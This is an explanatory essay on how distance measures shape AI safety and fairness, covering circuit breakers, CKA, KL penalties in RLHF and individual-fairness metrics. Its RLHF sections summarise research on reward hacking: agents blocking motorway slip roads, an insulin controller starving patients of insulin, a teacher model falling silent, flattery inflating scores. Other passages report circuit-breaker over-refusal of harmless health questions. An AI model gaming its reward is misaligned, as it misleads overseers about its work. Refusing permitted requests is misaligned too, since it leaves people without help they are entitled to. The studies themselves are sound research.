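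Zou and colleagues built the harmful set by having a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and replies across many categories. The harmless set contained ordinary instructional conversations and requests that sound dangerous but are not. For one model, they also added refusals so that it would keep refusing as before. When they trained on one category of harm at a time, protection against other categories depended largely on how close those were to the trained category. Training on a narrow category such as cybercrime gave less protection against other harms than training on a broad one. People threatened by a kind of abuse that nobody thought to list may therefore get less protection.

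In the original tests, compliance with harmful requests fell by about 90 per cent and scores on general ability by less than 1 per cent. One model's refusal rate on 500 ordinary requests rose from 2.0 to 3.4 per cent, and another's rose from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent. Later evaluations have been less favourable. Schwinn (2024) concluded in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original tests may have overestimated the protection.

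Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, adapted the method to longer conversations. It still prevented many harmful answers, but the models refused far more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about what an illegal drug does to the body, which someone worried about a friend's drug use may well ask. Lu and colleagues added such borderline requests to the training examples and used a loss that separates them from refusals. This avoided much of the extra refusal while keeping about the same protection. They still used cosine and Euclidean distance, so the improvement came from choosing which further examples to protect and training the models to do so.

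### A score for comparing networks

Developers may also want to know whether a smaller or retrained model still represents the world as the old one did. A popular score for this is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). In its simplest form it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

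X and Y hold the two networks' representations of the same inputs, with one row per input and each column shifted to an average of zero. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For each network, a second table lists how similar its representations are for every pair of inputs. The score is the cosine between these two similarity tables and ranges from 0 to 1.

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) notes that CKA reliably matched corresponding layers of networks with the same design but different random starting points, which several other measures failed to do. But a high CKA score doesn't guarantee that two networks share the information that matters for safety.

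Suppose a network describes requests with two uncorrelated numbers, one for length with a variance of 10 and one for harmfulness with a variance of 1. A second network keeps the length number but replaces the harmfulness number with random noise of the same variance. The CKA similarity score for the two networks is 100/101, or 0.99. In another pair, both numbers have a variance of 1 in the first network, and the second network multiplies the length number by 10, then divides it by 10 in the next layer. These two networks give identical answers, but their score is 0.71. A developer who relied on the score would prefer the network that can no longer recognise harmful requests.

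The score also depends on how similarity is tested. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that most versions of CKA gave stable scores with 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000 and was more sensitive to the choice of images. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA can underestimate the similarity of layers of different types.

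A measure that ignored every invertible transformation would avoid the score of 0.71, but Yao and colleagues cite a proof that such a measure generally cannot tell any two networks apart when their representations have at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs. Someone therefore has to decide which differences to ignore, and for a safety check that decision should depend on what the network has to get right.

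### Teaching a model which things people find alike

Distances inside vision models often differ from people's judgments. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes a model that placed lizards near plants and fruits of similar colour or texture. To correct such errors, the researchers adjusted one model to match people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures. They then had that model judge a huge number of new triples and trained other models to reproduce its judgments.

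To test the retrained models, they collected fresh judgments from 473 people. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original models agreed with the majority of people in 36 to 57 per cent of cases, where guessing gives 33. The retrained models agreed in 66 to 69 per cent. Most models also improved on fine distinctions within a category, reaching 59 to 63 per cent. Retraining moved lizards closer to other animals. The retrained models also recognised new categories better from a single example in 32 of 40 comparisons, so human judgments of likeness helped with tasks that have correct answers.

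An individual person agreed with the majority of the others in only 62 per cent of the broad cases. The models did better because they learned the typical answer, which few people give every time. If three of five people pick the lizard as the odd one out and two pick the fern, a model must pick the lizard to get a perfect score. Ignoring the minority's answer is harmless here, but it would matter if the pictures showed clothing or religious objects and a content filter used the distances to decide which ones resemble a banned symbol.

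Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that similarity may vary between individuals and cultures, that people's judgments contain flaws, and that their models don't account for context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reports that taking context into account brings models closer to people. This result fits Decock and Douven's view that people compare things in a different space for each context, but it doesn't settle whose judgments a model should learn when people in the same context disagree.

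### Why a harmless question gets refused

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot refuses to answer the question about what an illegal drug does to the body because the model's representation of the question is close to its representations of harmful requests. The refusal could have several causes, which call for different remedies.

The question's closeness to the harmful requests may be arbitrary. An engineer can test for this by rescaling the representations and adjusting the rest of the model so that its answers stay the same. If the question is now far from the harmful requests, the original distance was an accident of training that nobody chose or has a stake in keeping. Training with representations of fixed length, or using a measure that rescaling doesn't affect, will solve the problem.

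If the question stays close, the model may have inherited a bias from its data. The drug's name may appear in thousands of crime reports and only a few health leaflets, so any sentence containing it ends up near crime. A word's frequency can also distort distances. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression in which the cosine between two uses of a word with the same meaning fell by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubled. A word 1,000 times as common as another would therefore score about 0.1 lower. Rescaling every list to length 1 won't remove such a pattern, but more health leaflets in the training data might.

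The developers may also have put questions about illegal drugs in the harmful set on purpose, because they would rather have the chatbot refuse a worried friend than risk helping a dealer. More data and better algebra will not change those refusals, since the distance does what the developers intended. This is a value judgment, and the pharmacy's customers can dispute it if they know about it. An inherited bias can also become a value judgment. Once the developers know that the chatbot turns away people with health questions, leaving the distance as it is means accepting those refusals on those people's behalf.

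## Distance from a reference model in fine-tuning

Circuit breakers compare a model's internal representations with those of a frozen copy, but developers more often compare the two models' outputs. When they fine-tune a language model, they may penalize it for departing from the original, called the reference model. The reference model serves the same purpose as the baseline used to measure a robot's side effects.

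### Why training holds the model back

The penalty became common with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually works like this:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. The result is the reference model.
2. People compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives every answer a score.
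4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

The reward model learns from a limited range of answers, so it may give some nonsense a high score, and training on the score alone tends to find such nonsense. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give a second reason for the penalty. Even with a perfect score, the best strategy would be to produce only the highest-scoring text, so everyone who asked for a poem about autumn would get the same one. The usual objective is therefore

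maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here y is the answer to a request x, r is its score, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. The number β sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the reference model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers often estimate the divergence word by word, from the difference between the two models' log probabilities.

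### What the divergence counts

Here the KL divergence is the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become, averaged over the new model's answers. Suppose the reference model gives a recipe for a poison in one answer per million. Training raises this to one in a hundred, and all other answers become proportionally less likely. A service that gives a million answers a day would go from one recipe a day to 10,000.

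The recipe has become 10,000 times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21. But the recipe makes up only a hundredth of the answers, so it adds 0.092 to the divergence. The other answers have each become slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.010. The total is about 0.08 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

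χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · (π(y) / π_ref(y) − 1)

For the poison recipe it is about 100. The table compares this with other changes and includes the KL divergence with the two models swapped.

| Change from the reference model | KL(π‖π_ref) | KL(π_ref‖π) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison recipe rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 0.010 | 100 |
| Poison recipe rises from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 100,000 |
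| Poison recipe falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| "Certainly" replaces "Sure" more often, 70% instead of 50% | 0.082 | 0.087 | 0.16 |
| Women among surgeons in stories rise from 5% to 50% | 0.83 | 0.49 | 4.3 |
| An answer given 10% of the time disappears | 0.105 | infinite | 0.11 |

Neither the usual KL penalty nor chi-squared includes a term for harm. KL penalizes a model as much for using "Certainly" somewhat more often as for producing 10,000 poison recipes a day, and it penalizes writing as many women surgeons as men ten times as heavily. Chi-squared penalizes the recipes far more heavily, but only because they were rare in the reference model. A correct warning about a rare drug interaction would get the same chi-squared penalty of 100 if it became common in the same way.

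### Which model goes first

Most practical implementations use reverse KL, which puts the model in training first in the KL formula, according to *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026). Forward KL puts the reference model first. It averages over the reference model's answers, so it barely changes when the model in training starts giving answers the reference model rarely gives. In a simulation in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), 5 per cent of a model's outputs moved six standard deviations away from the rest. Forward KL rose from 0.043 to 0.094, while reverse KL rose from 0.043 to 0.745.

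Reverse KL penalizes the loss of an uncommon answer much less than forward KL does. Suppose one in ten of the reference model's answers about a rash describes how it looks on dark skin, and training removes those answers completely. The penalty is 0.105 under reverse KL and infinite under forward KL. Reverse KL therefore protects better against new kinds of answer, but forward KL is better for people who depend on an uncommon one.

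*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) uses forward KL to preserve the variety of a model's answers. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the answers more varied than mathematical reasoning needs. The choice of divergence is purely technical for a sum with one right answer, but it involves a value judgment for a question about a rash, because it affects whose illness goes unrecognised.

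Both orders of KL also ignore what words mean. In *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Na, Na and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reference model that labels a picture "cat". A new model that says "kitten" can be as far from it as one that says "table". They propose a version of the earth mover's distance, which counts moving probability between related words as a smaller change, and it outperformed KL in their tests. But someone has to set a distance for every pair of words. "Milligrams" and "micrograms" are closely related words, but a patient who takes milligrams instead of micrograms gets a thousand times the dose.

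### High scores for useless answers

A small KL divergence may not even prevent useless answers from getting a high average reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as the sum of an answer's true usefulness and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that with a heavy-tailed error, a model can reach any average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model, even though its answers are no more useful on average than the reference model's.

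To construct such a model, we pick a very high score t and give the answers that score above t a total probability of 10/t. This raises the average reward by about 10 or more. The new model's distance from the reference model depends on how rare those answers were in the reference model.

| Score t | Share of answers above t in the new model | KL if the original share was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if it was e^(−t) (light tail) |
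|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |

With a heavy tail, the new model can get the same reward with almost no divergence by relying on rarer and more extreme errors, while with a light tail the required divergence stays near 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that, with a light tail, weakening the penalty makes the best model's answers more and more useful if the error is independent of usefulness and usefulness has no upper limit.

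In tests of two open reward models, the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. A search also found texts with unusually high scores, but a model that produced the best of these in 1 per cent of its answers would be 13.35 nats from the reference model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The catastrophic case is therefore mathematically possible, but there is little sign of it in those reward models. Even where the mathematics guarantees that a catastrophic model exists, training may not find it.

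The reassuring result is not a reliable guide to practice either, because errors and usefulness are probably not independent. For example, flattery may raise the score while making the advice worse. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward. This is harmless if extreme scores are always errors. But if a share-trading agent's recorded gains and losses are capped, it receives the same penalty for a bad day that reaches the cap as for one that wipes out its clients' savings.

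### Small departures that add up

The penalty in RLHF compares the fine-tuned and reference models' choices one at a time. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows how this can go wrong with a simulated insulin controller for people with type 1 diabetes. The controller's reward prioritized saving money on insulin, but the true goal was the patient's health. Giving slightly less insulin each time keeps the controller's actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

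They therefore compare how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, and use the chi-squared divergence between those frequencies. Suppose the reward has a correlation of r with the true goal under the reference policy. The true improvement, in standard deviations, is then at least

(1/r) · (gain in reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

where the gain in reward is also in standard deviations. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, any gain above 0.6 guarantees a real improvement. If χ² is 100, as for the poison recipe, the gain has to exceed 6.

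The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with higher numbers better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Environment | No penalty | Reference policy | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
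| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Any of these penalties was much better than none. Without one, self-driving cars in the traffic simulation raised the average speed by blocking the slip roads onto a motorway, leaving drivers stuck there.

The case for chi-squared itself is less clear. For insulin, KL on states and actions scored −48.9, so nearly all of the improvement came from including states. In the pandemic simulation, KL on states alone scored best, at −10.24. Chi-squared made a large difference only in the grid world, where KL on states and actions scored 6.86. For the language model, a whole answer counts as one action, so the two ways of measuring coincide, and the 0.13 gap between chi-squared and KL is smaller than the variation between KL runs.

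The figures also use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward. A designer in the real world would not have access to the true reward, or to the hidden score that Krakovna and colleagues used to tune impact penalties.

### What developers do now

Several developers of open models have dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes this as common practice and reports that removing the penalty allowed freer updates without destabilising training or over-optimising the reward. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also states that recent large open systems have converged on omitting it. Dropping the penalty is easiest to defend for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and no reward model is needed to predict human preferences.

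Other papers keep some form of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that for mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better. In *APO* (2025), a model trained without the penalty reasoned better at first, then got worse as it forgot earlier knowledge. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. Each replacement resets the distance to zero, so a series of small departures can take the model a long way from where it started.

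*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces one stage of reinforcement learning with training on a weighted sum of KL divergences from more than ten expert models. The weights typically reflect how important each expert is, so developers have to decide how much mathematics, for example, matters compared with other subjects.

### The reference model as a default

A penalty for departure takes for granted that the reference model's behaviour is an acceptable default. Korbak and colleagues offer a justification based on Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence. The model that maximises the usual objective is

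π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reference model serves as the prior and the reward as the evidence. With β at 0.1, the poison recipe rises from one in a million to one in a hundred if its score is about 0.92 higher than that of every other answer.

This argument works well for fluency. The reference model has learned what sensible language looks like from an enormous amount of text, and the reward model contains much less information about it, so training should change the language only where the evidence is strong. But Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing β. The prior also reflects how likely a text is, which is a poor guide to how good it is.

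In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a different problem, that the reference model only imitates people. Suppose the people it learned from would never take a certain action, but the reference model gives that action a probability of one in a thousand because its data do not rule it out. A new model that takes the action equally often is at distance zero from the reference model and infinitely far from the people, and KL has no triangle inequality to prevent this.

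Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for cheerful replies from a simulated student and limiting its distance from the reference model to 20 nats per conversation. The model learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Switching to silence used much of the limit, but staying silent used little more. Even with a limit of 10 nats, the teacher often fell silent. That limit would allow behavior that occurs in roughly one in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers behave this way even that often.

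They propose a more cautious imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure what people would do, though nobody yet knows how to build one at a practical scale. They still prefer KL to total variation distance (half the l1 distance between two probability distributions), because a finite KL divergence at least ensures that outputs impossible under the reference model stay impossible after fine-tuning.

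Another objection is that the reference model carries the biases of its training text. Suppose it makes the surgeon a man in 95 of 100 stories, and people rate stories about men and women equally. Equal scores leave the proportions unchanged, so the trained model also makes the surgeon a man in 95 of 100 stories, whatever β is. If people instead prefer stories with a woman by 60 to 40, and the reward reflects this exactly, about 7 in 100 surgeons are women when β is 1.

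*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that this bias occurs even with a perfect reward, and that using other divergences of the same family does not remove it. In practice, the reward may share the bias. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on different base models.

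Developers can reply that they choose the examples that shape the reference model, so they can correct the default before this training begins. The usual penalty is also small for removing a rare harmful answer. In the table of changes, reducing the poison recipe from one in a hundred answers to one in a million adds only 0.010. But correcting a bias that affects most answers, like the one about surgeons, incurs a large penalty.

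Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for variety, so that the model gives each answer in proportion to how many people prefer it. That suits stories better than medicine, where a fifth of raters may prefer the wrong advice about antibiotics. Applying the bonus to every answer also made one small model write gibberish, so they apply it only to answers to which the reference model gives a high enough probability. For the rest, they penalise departures from the reference model. An answer in a dialect that rarely appears in the training text could fall below that cut-off, even if the person asking speaks that dialect.

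## Who should set the distance

In most of the methods discussed so far, the people who built the system also chose its distance metric, and few of them presented that choice as a decision about other people's interests. Researchers on algorithmic fairness have been more open about this, and those who defined fairness by a distance between people also asked who should set it.

### A distance between people

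Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wanted systems that sort people to treat similar people similarly. For a task such as lending, someone supplies a distance d(x, y) between 0 and 1 for every pair of applicants. The lender's system M gives each applicant a probability for every outcome. It satisfies the condition, known as individual fairness, if for every pair

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

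D can be the total variation distance. If the only outcomes are approval and refusal, this is the difference between the two people's chances of approval.

Suppose Tom and Nadia apply for the same loan, and the bank gives Tom a 90 per cent chance. Nadia moved to the country two years ago, so she has little credit history, but she has paid nearly all her bills on time.

| Distance based on | Tom | Nadia | d | Lowest chance the bank may give Nadia |
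|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score, divided by its maximum of 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Share of the last 40 bills paid late | 0% | 5% | 0.05 | 85% |

The bank can estimate from past loans how well each feature predicts repayment. But if earlier lenders turned away people like Nadia, the records contain few of them. The bank also can't learn from the records how large a difference in treatment a given difference in risk justifies. If the bank divides the gap in credit scores by 500 instead of 1,000, the distance doubles to 0.80 and Nadia's chance may be as low as 10 per cent.

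The condition rules out some common practices. For example, under the credit-score distance, a bank can't approve only applicants with scores of at least 600, because applicants with scores of 599 and 600 are just 0.001 apart but would have approval chances of 0 and 1. The condition is weak in other ways. It limits the gap between Tom's and Nadia's chances without determining whose should be higher, and a bank that refuses everybody satisfies it under any distance.

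### Regulators and experts

Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one. They wanted it to be public and open to revision, and to reflect society's best approximation where nobody knows the truth. Lenders could then pursue their own interests as long as they met the fairness condition. Each metric is for one task, which gives it the context that Goodman thought similarity needs.

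An official metric can still permit serious unfairness. In one of their examples, a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and the distance between people is based on their credit scores. Nine-tenths of the minority are in the low-score group, along with an equal number of other people, and everyone in that group sees an advert for a loan on worse terms. A hostile lender could replace this advert with an offensive one that would drive away 90 per cent of the minority but only 10 per cent of everyone else. The lender would still be treating similar people similarly, because everyone in the low-score group would see the same advert.

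One proposed remedy is to adjust the distance so that the strongest members of the minority count as similar to the strongest members of the majority. The rationale is that scores don't measure potential that people lacked the resources to develop. A regulator has to decide whether to make this adjustment, because leaving the distance unchanged also affects who sees which loan.

The main practical objection is that regulators have no agreed metric to impose. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) reports that practitioners dismissed individual fairness as impractical because most tasks have no widely accepted metric. Credit scores and insurance risk scores are the usual examples of existing metrics, but lenders and insurers use them to predict losses, not to decide who deserves equal treatment. Official figures also tend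 to suit the setting they were written for. The walking speed in the factory-robot standard, for example, leaves out children.

Even with an agreed metric, a regulator may have to accept exceptions. In *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, Rothblum and Yona (2018) prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that, for some tasks, no efficient algorithm can find a useful predictor that satisfies the condition for every pair. They therefore allow the condition to fail for a small share of pairs. If that share is 1 per cent, a lender could violate the condition for every pair that includes a member of a group making up 0.5 per cent of the population, or 5,000 people in a city of a million. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that small groups may face discrimination under their version, so choosing the permitted share is also a value judgment.

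Domain experts can supply knowledge that regulators lack. Dwork and colleagues mention a cardiology project that finds similar patients by comparing scans and doctors' reports, although it did not yet provide the distance they needed. They also consider asking a panel for the distance between pairs of people. A group of 200 people has 19,900 pairs, so one expert spending 20 seconds on each would need about 110 hours. If the panel judged fewer pairs, the remaining distances would have to be estimated.

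The main weakness of expert panels is that their expertise may not cover the disputed question. Cardiologists know which hearts are alike, but that doesn't tell them whether two patients of different ages should wait equally long for surgery. The election experts who voted on ballot noise had a similar problem.

### Learning a distance from jurors

Researchers can also infer a distance from people's judgments about individual cases. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) tried this with criminal defendants in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*. The COMPAS tool scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and US judges use it in bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica had collected COMPAS scores, and records of who reoffended, for 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida.

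The researchers recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the answers of the 20 who passed the attention checks and took at least 45 minutes. Each person read the demographics and criminal history of the same 200 defendants. They rated on a five-point scale how likely each defendant was to reoffend within two years, and said whether they would grant bail. They took about 71 minutes on average, or 21 seconds per defendant.

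Wang and colleagues inferred similarity from people's risk ratings instead of asking about it directly, treating defendants with equal or close ratings as similar. They used three methods to fit Mahalanobis distances to 140 of the defendants. On the other 60, the learned distances predicted ratings slightly better than Euclidean distance did and were clearly better at deciding which of two defendants was closer to a third. When the researchers used COMPAS's own scores instead of people's ratings, the gain was modest. Euclidean distance got 31 to 40 per cent of comparisons wrong, depending on how far apart the scores had to be, and the better of two learned versions got 29 to 38 per cent wrong.

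These distances describe which defendants the jurors thought equally likely to reoffend, but the jurors disagreed widely about how to treat a given risk. On average, they granted bail to 18.9 per cent of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but one juror granted it to 76.5 per cent of them and others granted it to none. The learned distances do not reflect this disagreement because they are based only on the risk ratings. Wang and colleagues also do not explain how they combined the 20 people's ratings.

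The payment may also have influenced the answers. Participants gained 10 cents for each bail decision that matched the record of who reoffended and lost 10 cents for each that did not. This encouraged them to predict the record, whether or not they thought it was a fair basis for keeping someone in jail.

### Two simple methods

Mukherjee and colleagues present two methods that learn a squared Mahalanobis distance between representations. Both methods set the distance's weights using comparisons between cases rather than how much the data vary.

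The FACE method starts from groups of comparable examples, which differ only in ways that should not matter for the task. It finds the directions in which the members of a group vary most and removes them from the distance. If a group consists of the same CV under 50 different names, the name no longer affects the distance. But if the CVs also differ in experience, the distance may ignore some of those differences too.

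EXPLORE starts from pairs that people have labelled as comparable or not. It assumes that people call a pair at distance d comparable with probability 2/(1 + e^d), which is 1 at distance 0, about 0.54 at distance 1 and less than 0.1 at distance 3. It then looks for the weights that make the labels most likely. It makes less use of large comparable groups than FACE, but handles inconsistent labels better.

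In one test, the researchers treated 1,200 popular baby names as comparable, because an applicant's name should not affect how a program screens their CV. They examined seven unwanted associations in a model's representations of words, such as between African-American names and unpleasant words. Either method made five of the seven statistically undetectable, whereas two earlier correction methods left all seven detectable. Harmless associations, such as between flowers and pleasant words, remained.

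A second test used data on who earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers counted a man and a woman as comparable if both earned more than that or neither did, and counted any two people as not comparable if only one of them did. Training with the resulting distance made predictions consistent across race and gender about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 86.5 per cent for an ordinary network. An earlier distance had reached 98 per cent with the same training method.

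In both tests, the researchers' own rules determined which cases counted as comparable. The rule about names is easy to defend, but the rule about income uses existing pay as its standard. If an employer pays a man $55,000 and a woman $45,000 for the same job, the rule labels them not comparable, and the method searches for weights that increase the distance between them.

### Bias and disagreement in the judgments

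Replacing such rules with human judgments may only move the problem. The philosopher Will Fleisher has objected that people's similarity judgments may contain the bias that the metric is supposed to prevent. EXPLORE can tolerate random errors, because they partly cancel out, but not a prejudice that most labellers share. If most of them think a three-year career break makes two applicants very different, the learned distance will place parents who stayed at home far from everyone else. The fairness condition then allows an employer to treat those parents worse.

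Mukherjee and colleagues assume that in many areas people agree about fairness more than they disagree, and they want the metric to encode that agreement. This is a reasonable aim for names on a CV. But a metric learned only from agreed cases still returns a distance for every pair, so it also settles the disputed cases, and users may not be able to tell which distances reflect agreement.

Averaging a panel's answers doesn't resolve its disagreement. Suppose half the panel thinks a ten-year-old conviction puts two job applicants 0.9 apart, and the other half thinks 0.1. The average is 0.5, which none of them believes. An employer who gives the applicant without a conviction an 80 per cent chance of an interview could then give the applicant with one a 30 per cent chance. Half the panel would find that far too low, but the published metric would not record their objection.

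### When the choice changes the verdict

Who chooses the distance matters less if every reasonable distance leads to the same verdict. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, compared three distances in two simulations. In one, an agent hires applicants for a team of 100 people, and in the other, it decides which card payments need an extra identity check. The researchers used each distance to score the agents' policies for individual fairness, with 0 as the best possible score.

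Bray-Curtis divides the total difference between two records by their combined size. The other two distances have different names, but their printed formulas are equivalent and gave identical scores. Both add up the differences to a total s and convert it to e^(−0.1·s).

| Ten policies for | Scores under Bray-Curtis | Scores under the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | −70 to −140 | −40 to −98 |
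| Fraud detection | −563 to −689 | −125 to −148 |

Cimpean and colleagues conclude that the choice of formula matters more for fraud detection than for hiring, and the policy rankings support this. In hiring, the ten policies ranked the same under both formulas, except that two neighbours swapped places. In fraud detection, the same policy ranked first under both, but the one ranked last under Bray-Curtis ranked fifth under the other formula. A card company that had to justify its policy to customers could choose the formula that made it look better.

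Part of the difference may come from a mistake. For two identical payments, Bray-Curtis gives 0, as a distance should, but e^(−0.1·s) gives 1, so as printed it measures similarity. The experiment shows that a fairness score can depend heavily on the formula, but it doesn't show that people with different values would prefer different formulas.

### Reading the judgments off a model

It may be easier to criticise a finished metric than to write one. *Individual Fairness Revisited* (Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020) therefore starts from a model and looks for its minimal metric. The model is fair under this metric, but not under any other metric of the same kind that never gives a pair of individuals a larger distance. People can then examine the metric and decide whether to accept it.

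If any kind of distance is allowed, the minimal metric is just the difference between the model's outputs, which reveals nothing new. Yeom and Fredrikson therefore consider only weighted lp metrics. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient β and adds up the results, the gap between two people's scores satisfies

|h(x) − h(y)| = |Σ βᵢ·(xᵢ − yᵢ)| ≤ Σ |βᵢ|·|xᵢ − yᵢ|

The right-hand side is an l1 distance whose weights are the absolute coefficients. The two sides are equal when every difference changes the score in the same direction, so the inequality could fail with smaller weights.

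Suppose a bank's model adds 0.01 for every £1,000 of income and 0.05 for every year at the current address, and subtracts 0.1 for every missed payment. Its minimal metric is

d = 0.01·(gap in income) + 0.05·(gap in years) + 0.1·(gap in missed payments)

So five years at one address count as much as £25,000 of income. A tenant whose landlords keep selling the property can see that exchange rate and dispute it, much as the residents could dispute the tidying robot's rate for moved objects.

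The metric leaves out some of what a critic needs to know. Because the weights are absolute values, they don't show whether a long stay at one address helps or hurts an applicant. A weight of zero on race means the model doesn't use race directly, but a postcode may carry much of the same information.

Minimal metrics are hard to compute for neural networks, so Yeom and Fredrikson make the network fit a chosen metric instead. They run the network on many copies of a person's record, each with random noise added, and use the share of copies that get each answer. With suitable noise, this guarantees individual fairness under any weighted lp metric, apart from a small error from using a limited number of copies. The technique comes from research on adversarial examples. On data for detecting epileptic seizures, the network was 96.6 per cent accurate, and the technique lowered that by at most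 0.2 percentage points under l1 and l2.

In these experiments, the weights came from linear models trained on the same data, so a feature was allowed to make more difference if it had been useful for prediction. One dataset contained the Chicago police's scores for how likely people were to be involved in a shooting. A regulator who adopted the weights from that dataset would let past police scores determine which differences between people may count.

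### Menus, sliders and the people affected

Dwork and colleagues also suggest letting users choose from a menu of metrics, each protecting different attributes. They leave open whether it makes sense to apply different metrics to different people. This would be difficult for Tom and Nadia because the condition needs a single number for the pair, and she would probably choose the distance based on bills while he might choose the one based on credit scores.

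A menu may also give the choice to the wrong person. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) discusses Amazon's face-recognition service Rekognition, whose customers, such as police forces, use a slider to set how confident a match must be. The people the service wrongly identifies cannot change that setting. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the service to search a collection of arrest photographs for members of Congress, 40 per cent of the members it wrongly matched were people of colour, which the ACLU called disproportionate. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the threshold lower than the company recommended for such a sensitive task.

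Dobbe and colleagues argue that by "safe", Amazon meant that the service worked as designed for its customers, while the ACLU meant that vulnerable people were protected from harm. A more accurate count of false matches would not settle which meaning should apply. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, Dobbe and colleagues hold that people can still make reasoned choices between values that have no common scale, and that developers should not make those choices alone.

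They want the people affected to be able to object at every stage. Designers would discuss with them what the system may model, and engineers would agree on tests that those people find acceptable. After release, people would need ways to complain and withdraw. If disagreement persists during design, not building the system should remain an option.

This would give a wrongly identified person a say, which a slider does not. But Dobbe and colleagues report no trial of their proposal and give no rule for deciding when an objection should prevail. Letting one objector stop a hospital robot may make patients wait longer for water, while a majority vote may overrule a patient who cannot move out of the robot's way. Consultation is also unlikely to produce a single number that suits everyone, as people's comfort ratings for robots showed.

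### What a safety report could disclose

Whoever sets a distance, other people can dispute it only if they know what it is. Dwork and colleagues called for lenders, colleges and advertisers to make their metrics public, and developers could do the same in their safety reports. An entry for the tidying robot might look like this, with invented details:

| Choice | What the robot uses | Who chose it, and how |
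|---|---|---|
| Features | number of objects moved, cost of repairs | engineers, who left out which object moved because the camera often misidentified things |
| Weights | one moved object counts as £75 of damage | the median answer of 40 residents, whose answers ranged from £5 to £400 |
| Combination | l1, the sum of both | engineers, so that every moved object counts even after a breakage |
| Comparison point | the room as it would be without the robot | engineers, after an earlier version took toys away from a child |
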